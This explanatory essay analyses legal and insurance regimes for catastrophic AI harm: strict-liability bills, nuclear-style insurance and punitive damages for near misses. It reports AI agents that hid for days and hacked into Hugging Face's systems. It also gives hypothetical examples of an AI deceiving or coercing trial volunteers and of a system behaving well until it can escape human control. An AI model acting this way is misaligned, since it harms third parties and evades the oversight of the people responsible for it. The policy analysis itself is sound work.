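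Hernández's objection to outcome definitions has little force under strict liability, because the lawsuit comes after the catastrophe, when 100 deaths are good evidence that the model could cause that many. The drawback is that nobody has to approve a model before its release.

Once both thresholds are met, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each is liable for the whole amount. Suppose an attack causes $2 billion of property damage, and a court attributes 30 percent to the company that trained the original model and 70 percent to another frontier developer that modified it. The victims may collect all $2 billion from the first company, which can then claim $1.4 billion from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first bears the loss of that $1.4 billion.

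The first company would be worse off if a start-up below the compute threshold had made the modification. The Act exempts start-ups, ordinary business customers, cloud providers, universities and end users, though victims can still sue them under other laws. These exemptions make claims simpler, but the developer may have to pay most of the damages when a business carelessly gives an agent too much access.

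A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can copy and run, would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those caused by modified versions. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm brings back some of the argument about what the developer should have expected, which strict liability is supposed to avoid.

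Under the bill, victims could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering their injury. A contract could not take away this right or make a customer cover the developer's liability. A state's attorney general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit in infrastructure cases. The bill does not cap compensation or require insurance.

### Cases near the thresholds

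| Case | Strict liability under the ARCH Act? |
|---|---|
| An attack kills 99 people, badly injures 499 and destroys exactly $1 billion of property | No, because each figure is just too low |
| A developer's models cause 8 deaths a month for a year | No, the total is 96 |
| They cause 9 deaths a month for a year | Yes, the total is 108 |
| A company whose largest training run took 9.9 × 10^25 operations builds a model that kills 1,000 people | No, the company is not a frontier developer |
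| A company that has passed 10^26 builds a much smaller model that kills 100 people | Yes, because the compute test applies to the company |
| An attack cuts a city's power for an hour | Unclear, because "significant" has no number |
| An open-weight model causes a catastrophe five years and one day after release | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because two clauses conflict. The open-weights clause covers only five years, but another clause makes every developer in the "chain of development" liable with no time limit, and that chain includes anyone who released the weights. A developer would probably succeed in arguing that the specific clause overrides the general one. The drafters also apply the open-weights clause and several exemptions to "high-capability" models, a term they never define. They presumably mean frontier models, but a company facing a billion-dollar claim would argue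 that the term is unclear.

The harm threshold creates a large jump in what a developer owes. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death and victims have a 40 percent chance of proving negligence. After 99 deaths, the developer expects to pay 0.4 × 99 × 10, or $396 million. After 100, when strict liability applies, it owes $1 billion. The hundredth death adds about $600 million to its liability, so its lawyers would have a strong incentive to argue that one of the victims, such as an elderly patient, died of another cause.

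Companies do not plan how many deaths they cause, so they are unlikely to cluster at 99 deaths, just below the harm threshold, the way French companies cluster at 49 employees. They could, however, keep training compute at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and they would gain much more by avoiding strict liability than by avoiding a duty to publish a safety framework. The bill limits this incentive by applying the compute test to the company, so a developer that has already passed 10^26 operations gains nothing by training its next model with less. The group's own summary describes the 10^26 test as applying to the model, which would remove this limit.

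A popular product can reach a threshold of 100 deaths in 12 months even if the risk to each user is low. If a billion people use a model, one death for every ten million users is enough. A rival model with a million users would have to be a thousand times as deadly per user to reach the threshold. Counting total deaths makes sense for victims, since total harm matters, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous each use is.

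The 2024 proposal would have reduced the jump in liability, because developers of less capable models would have been presumed negligent. The same presumption could apply to smaller harms, so that the families of 99 victims would not have to prove what happened inside the laboratory. The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a separate *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It does not depend on the ARCH Act's figures for deaths and damage.

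An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses nearly the same figures for the opposite purpose. It defines "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and would protect developers from liability for such harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A careful developer whose model caused 100 deaths might owe nothing under SB 3444, but would be liable for all the damage under the other bill.

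Congress could override the law of a state that adopted the ARCH Act. Saxena describes a House proposal that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving state rules on the use of AI in place. The ARCH Act expressly covers development and training, so if the proposal passed, a developer would have a good argument that it displaced at least part of the Act.

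### Hawley and Murphy's bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced on 1 October with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, requires fault, contrary to Hawley's own slogan. It would extend the main federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk.

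The test for developers is therefore close to negligence, but with possible prison terms. "Reasonable safeguards" is a vague standard, but it gives a careful company a defence. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also let federal and state attorneys general go to court to block hacking offences, including attempts.

The bill closes a gap in current law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to show when a company didn't know what its agent was doing. Under the new bill, it would be enough to show that the company should have known what its agent was able to do.

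On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a different bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Sponsors use discussion drafts to collect comments before formally introducing a bill.

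Hawley and Murphy's bill was still pending in November, and it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats were already preparing their own AI liability bills for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

To win a negligence claim against OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took too little care and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. Its evidence that OpenAI took too little care looks fairly good. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it had reason to expect that they might try to hack their way out. Yet hundreds of them reached another company's systems after days of concealment. Even if other laboratories isolate their agents no better, that is no defence, as the tugboat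 case shows.

Hugging Face may find it harder to show a recoverable loss. Most of its loss was probably the cost of investigating and securing its systems, and American courts often don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Deleted data or damaged equipment would make the claim stronger.

Product liability fits the incident badly, although Sen. Josh Hawley insists that agents are products. The agents mainly ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and product liability normally starts when a company sells or supplies something. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would help someone injured by a released chatbot much more than it would help Hugging Face.

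A claim that OpenAI carried on an abnormally dangerous activity would probably fail too. Few companies run thousands of hacking agents, so the activity is uncommon enough to qualify. But the Restatement also requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. If better isolation would have contained the agents, Judge Posner's reasoning about the leaking railway car applies, and negligence law is enough. Evidence that OpenAI had been careless would therefore weaken Hugging Face's claim.

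The ARCH Act would remove that problem by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, but Hugging Face would still get nothing. Nobody died, there is no sign of property damage near $1 billion, and a brief intrusion into a site for AI developers probably would not count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm threshold excludes small accidents from strict liability, but it also excludes an incident that OpenAI itself called the most severe of its kind involving its models so far.

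Hugging Face would have had its strongest case under Hawley and Murphy's bill, if the bill had been in force. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they might. The case would then have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in the negligence claim. A prosecutor who treated OpenAI as the operator would have had to prove recklessness, which is harder.

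The CLAIM Act is meant for victims like Hugging Face, which had no contract for the agents and no say in how OpenAI ran them. Whether Hugging Face would win a case under the Act depends on how much fault the final text requires.

### Suing for an order

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the break-in on 29 September. It sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

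An injunction suits this incident better than damages because it addresses future break-ins and doesn't depend on how much the last one cost. It would also turn a general duty into a fairly bright line for OpenAI, since after another break-in the judge would mainly have to decide whether the company's agents had permission.

LASST first has to show that it can sue under California's unfair-competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. That may be hard for a campaign group when the attack was on someone else. The computer-access law generally requires that the defendant acted knowingly. LASST argues that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by blaming the AI, and courts tend to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. But even if OpenAI is responsible for what its AI did, that doesn't prove the company knew what the AI was doing.

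Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He doesn't face the same difficulty, because a state can enforce its consumer protection laws without having lost anything. He is asking for a much broader order that would, among other things, require OpenAI to stop developing new models unless a third party had approved its safeguards.

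## Damage too large for a company to pay

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it causes, but victims can't collect more than the company has. A defendant that can't pay the damages it could owe is called judgment-proof. Its victims bear the unpaid part, and a company that expects this has less reason to prevent accidents.

In the earlier example, a company can spend 0, 2 or 5 on care each time it does a dangerous job, and an accident costs a stranger 100. If the company is strictly liable but worth only 20, it can never pay more than 20.

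| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society | Company's expected payment | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4% | 6 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3% | 8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The company takes no care because that is its cheapest choice, although spending 2 on care would be best for society. It also does too many jobs. The five jobs in the example were worth 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3 to the company, and each now costs it only 2, so it does them all. The jobs are worth 36 in total but cost society 50, a net loss of 14. A company that could pay for the damage would have done three jobs carefully, for a gain of 10.

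A company can have enough reason to take precautions even if it couldn't pay for all the damage from an accident. Spending 2 on precautions cuts the chance of an accident by six percentage points, so under strict liability it is worthwhile for any company with more than about 33 to lose. Under negligence, the company needs only a little over 20 to lose, because it owes nothing if it spends 2.

Compulsory insurance can restore the company's incentive to take care. If an insurer has to cover the full 100 and can see how much care the company takes, it will charge 10, 4 or 3 per job depending on that care, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The company's total cost is then lowest if it spends 2 on care. It would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because care and the premium together cost 6 per job and going uninsured costs 2.

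An insurer that can't observe care will assume the company takes none and charge a premium of 10. The company then has no reason to take care, because the premium is the same either way, but it does only the job worth 12. Society gains 2, which is much less than a gain of 10 but far better than a loss of 14.

### Harm that nobody can insure

A company that caused human extinction could expect to pay nothing, however rich it was, because no claimant or court would remain. Weil groups extinction with two lesser kinds of disaster, those that stop the legal system from working and those too expensive for any insurer. He told AXRP that current insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. At the same value, a disaster that killed a million people would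 cost $10 trillion.

### The nuclear solution

The nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s, when nobody had data on reactor accidents and suppliers were unwilling to build power plants without protection from lawsuits. Governments made a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and required it to carry insurance. In return, most capped the operator's liability and promised some public money if the insurance ran out.

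They also channelled liability, placing all of it on the operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims can sue the power company but not the valve's manufacturer. They don't have to work out who was responsible, and dozens of suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. But suppliers have less reason to be careful, unless the operator demands it in their contracts. In 2016 a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over the Fukushima accident because Japanese law channels liability to the operator.

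| Law | Operator's liability | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| US Price-Anderson Act | Capped at about $16.3 billion per accident | $500 million of insurance, then up to about $166 million per reactor from the owners of some 95 reactors |
| Paris Convention, as revised | At least €700 million | Insurance, then public funds up to a total of €1.5 billion in countries that joined a supplementary treaty |
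| Vienna Convention, as revised | At least 300 million special drawing rights, an IMF unit of account (roughly $400 million) | Insurance, with the state allowed to provide up to half |
| Japanese law | Unlimited | 120 billion yen of insurance or state indemnity per site, then the operator's own assets, with possible state aid |

The Paris Convention mainly covers western Europe, and the Vienna Convention covers many countries in eastern Europe and elsewhere. Both set minimum liability amounts, so a government may demand more. Some countries still belong only to the original Vienna Convention of 1963, which has a far lower minimum.

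The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the federal government. Congress later replaced the federal money with the second layer, which the industry pays only after an accident. The owner of each reactor then owes at most about $25 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds $16.3 billion, Congress has to decide what to do, and it has made no fixed promise to pay. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and no American accident has ever reached the second layer.

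Every owner pays for a serious accident at any plant, so the owners have a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

### Fukushima

Japan's law did not cap the operator's liability when a tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The operator, TEPCO, had 120 billion yen of cover for the site and has since paid more than 11 trillion yen in compensation, over 90 times as much. That is about $73 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, more than four times the American cap, and it excludes the cost of dismantling the reactors.

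TEPCO could not have paid this by itself. The Japanese government created a public fund to lend it the money, and took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies are repaying the fund over decades, partly from what their customers pay for electricity. Unlimited liability therefore got victims far more than the insurance would have, but only because the state kept the company out of bankruptcy. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money, but its lenders avoided the losses that bankruptcy would have caused them.

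### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics call a cap on liability a subsidy, because the operator gets the profits from a reactor while other people bear the cost of the worst accidents. If an accident caused $300 billion of damage, the American cap would leave about $284 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the cap is worth about $2.8 million a year per reactor to the operator. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth about $28 million.

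Published estimates of the subsidy vary about as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the estimates equal 0.28 and 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both are small compared with the price of electricity, but neither is reliable because the chance of a very large accident is so uncertain.

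Defenders of liability caps reply that a company cannot pay more than its assets anyway, so a legal cap well above those assets takes little from victims. They add that victims gain from compulsory insurance, which provides money an uninsured company would not have had, and from not having to prove fault.

This is a good argument for compulsory insurance but a weaker one for capping liability. A government can require insurance up to a fixed amount and still leave the company liable for the rest with everything it owns. Germany required its reactor operators to have 2.5 billion euros of cover and set no limit on their liability. The insurer's risk ends at the limit of the policy, so the operator's unlimited liability doesn't make the policy harder to sell.

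Using public money to underwrite private AI companies also raises a question of fairness. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify it if the companies' products, unlike vaccines or renewable energy, do not clearly provide a public good.

### The nuclear model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), AI policy researcher Cristian Trout proposes applying most of this system to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or the infrastructure affected. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability would be capped.

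Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias in which developers lead the industry. The most successful developer may well be the one that most underestimates the danger, because it hesitates least. A premium makes that developer pay for the risk now, based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own.

He defends the cap partly by arguing that liability far above about $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. But getting developers to do less is one of the main benefits of strict liability when an activity may be worth less than the harm it risks. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil rejects the cap for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but don't know how to do the same for a very capable AI.

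### Trout's narrower case

Trout had treated judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the main reason for compulsory insurance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), he reports that he was surprised to conclude otherwise. He estimated that even a company with several policies could get at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. Many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. OpenAI's value has since risen to $852 billion, according to Reuters, which strengthens his conclusion in its case. His conclusion has little bearing on a disaster costing trillions.

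He now thinks other problems matter more. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Each pays for its own safety research, but its competitors can use the results. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet each company would rather let the others pay to prevent one. The founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

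An insurer that covers all the leading developers could correct some of this, because it would benefit from safety research whichever company used it. But Trout thinks a badly designed law would achieve almost nothing.

| Feature | Design Trout expects to fail | Design he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
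| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks, which the insurer may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Permitted insurers | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no subsidiary that insures just its parent |

Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary, which insurers call a pure captive. The ban on subsidiaries matters because a captive has little reason to contradict its owner about what is safe.

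No insurer sells the cover that Trout recommends. Insurers told him that a policy for a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year, and he expects the market to fail above about $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit, or $1 million to $10 million a year for $2 billion of cover.

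Insurers have been moving away from covering AI-related damage. State insurance officials had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from business policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information described in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they own together, as American nuclear companies did for some of their risks. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests also raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Buyers would put up money as collateral against a defined AI catastrophe and receive regular payments from the developer in return. Regulators could require developers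 to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

Insurance also depends on liability. A company that never has to pay its victims has no reason to insure against their claims, and the insurer has no reason to prevent the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this objection to a California policy report that suggested insurance alone could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

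Trout has a professional interest in this debate because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risks. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with Dattani and Kvist, disclosed that he was consulting for AIUC and that his two co-authors had founded it. By January 2026 he was a research fellow there. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. AIUC would probably benefit from almost any law that made AI insurance more common, although Trout's proposal is not an obvious sales pitch, since his preferred insurer is a non-profit owned by the developers.

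### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can make AI safer, because insurers have mostly failed to improve computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that most companies did not have to report cyberattacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

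Insurers could not easily tell which customers were careful either. Their long questionnaires often missed whether a company had set up its protections properly, and a stricter insurer risked losing customers to a more relaxed one. Most premiums came to depend on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same as before. Insurers also had little evidence about which protections worked best.

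Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to be at least as hard for many AI risks. A victim may never learn that an attacker used AI, and experts agree little on how to make advanced models safe. Because many businesses depend on the same few models, one failure could produce more claims at once than insurers can pay. They think California was right to use SB 53 to require reports from developers rather than expand liability, since the reports would give insurers and governments better data.

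Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Testers can also attack an AI model cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium helps. An insurer that knows only how widely a company deploys its models can charge more for wider deployment. Similarly, the insurer in the earlier example that charged 10 for every job could not make the company careful, but it stopped the company from doing the four jobs that were worth less than the harm they risked. Such a premium would be useful if the main danger is that developers release too much too soon, but Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is much stronger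 if developers need to be more careful with each model.

The nuclear record supports Trout's argument less than he suggests. He says insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which he considers roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Whether the insurers were right depends on what counts as serious. Reactors worldwide have melted down about once in 4,000 reactor-years, which is closer to the government's estimate. Safety at American plants has improved greatly since the 1970s, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but a strict public regulator also oversaw the plants throughout.

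He accepts that insurers price unforeseen risks badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their cover. He recommends that insurers regularly work through hypothetical AI disasters so that fewer surprise them.

Both sides agree that an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. This made it harder for the customer to learn from the attack. Strict liability removes the motive to hide evidence of negligence, though a company may still want to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

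### Damages for near misses

Insurance can't cover an extinction, so Weil would charge companies for the risk of one when they cause smaller accidents. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They sue for their injuries. The accident also shows that the company released a system that ignored what its makers wanted and might have done something far worse.

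Under Weil's proposal, each victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, an extra sum that courts usually reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. The punitive part would be

*N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

where *N* is the harm that victims could never in practice recover, multiplied by its probability when the company trained or released the system. *CP* is this victim's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm that one would have expected from the company's conduct. *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this victim's injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

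Suppose the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, whose lives a court values at $10 million each. The expected harm, *N*, is then $10 billion. One patient receives $200,000 of an expected $200 million in total compensation, so the patient's share is 0.001. The elasticity for this injury is 0.4 and the average is 0.8, which gives a relative elasticity of 0.5. The punitive damages are $10 billion × 0.001 × 0.5, or $5 million.

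If the accidents turn out as expected, the victims' punitive damages total about $10 billion. The company therefore pays for the large risk even though the disaster never happened. A precaution that halved the large risk would save it $5 billion, even if it prevented none of the small accidents.

### Guessing the size of the risk

A court would have to estimate *N*, which is much harder than adding up medical bills. If one expert puts the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, *N* is $10 billion or $10 million, and the patient's punitive damages are $5 million or $5,000. Weil suggests testing whether a model can cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the results. He thinks large jury errors are acceptable as long as they don't lean consistently in one direction, since companies respond to what they expect to pay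 on average. This reasoning works for a company that faces hundreds of claims, but one that expects a single large case may prefer to spend its money on lawyers.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more rigid formula that would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise with the number of items an accident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that Hanson's weighting is arbitrary. This is again a choice between a rule and a standard, but nobody knows enough to write a good rule.

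### Hiding the small accidents

Companies could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil's formula partly guards against this. Suppose 1,000 victims with equal claims each receive $10 million in punitive damages. If the company prevents half of the small accidents and leaves *N* unchanged, *CT* falls by half and each remaining victim's share doubles, so the company still pays $10 billion in punitive damages. But if it prevents all of the small accidents, nobody can sue and it pays nothing.

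The company therefore has little extra reason to remove only some of the visible failures, but an enormous incentive to remove them all. Weil acknowledges that this is a form of Goodharting. He would give heavy weight to the elasticities, so that companies pay most for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the large risk. That helps when such an accident happens, but a court can't apply the weighting if the company has trained its model to avoid those accidents.

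Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If that amount is $10 billion, they can cover $10 trillion, which is the harm from the million deaths in the example. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they can cover $100 billion. Some dangers may give no warning, because a capable system with the goal of escaping human control might behave perfectly until it could succeed.

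His calculation requires far more near misses when the harm is extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Covering that amount would take 8 million near misses for every extinction. Weil's own paper uses a higher insurable limit of $1 trillion, which reduces the number to 80,000. Near-miss damages could still make companies more careful, but companies would pay for only a small part of the risk.

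An incident must also injure someone who can win a lawsuit. If Hugging Face can't recover its losses from the break-in, for example, a court has no award to add punitive damages to.

Weil acknowledges most of these limits. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he concedes that a lack of warnings would defeat his method. If warnings seem likely to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as with new medicines. He also doubts that American courts will adopt his proposal on their own. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far those damages may exceed compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be acceptable, and the patient's ratio is 25 to 1. A statute that warned companies in advance might have a better chance.

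### A fee before training

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that damages for near misses would give developers a noisy signal about what to fix. He proposes instead that anyone training a model above a certain size be required to join a government insurance programme and pay a risk-based fee before each training run. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely they are.

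Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their own models, but they would want to report a low risk. Trout therefore proposes that a company's answers affect its competitors' fees but not its own. The company would then have no reason to understate its competitors' risk unless they all colluded, which Trout proposes punishing with heavy fines.

He would also use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to pay experts for honest answers. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards opinions that turn out to be more common than predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts say a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the group predicted that only 15 percent would, they earn a bonus. If most of the others answer honestly, each expert does best by answering honestly too. But the method can't correct a mistake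 that nearly all the experts share.

Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Trout would use quadratic financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The method favours research that several companies find useful, which they are least likely to pay for alone.

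Trout criticises the old American scheme for nuclear power because it based each plant's fee on its maximum output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. The fee he proposes for AI would depend partly on training compute, adjusted for better training methods. It would have the same fault unless the survey could distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Weil makes a similar objection to taxing AI in general. He argues that if officials could measure how dangerous a model is before its release, they could decide whether to allow the release instead of taxing it.

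The fee has one clear advantage over near-miss damages, because the state can collect it without waiting for an accident. For extinction it is really a tax, as Trout recognises, since no government would be left to pay a claim. If the experts gave a training run a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the fee at $10 million per life would be $80 billion. Very few developers could pay that, so for most the fee would work as a ban until they persuaded the experts that the risk was lower.
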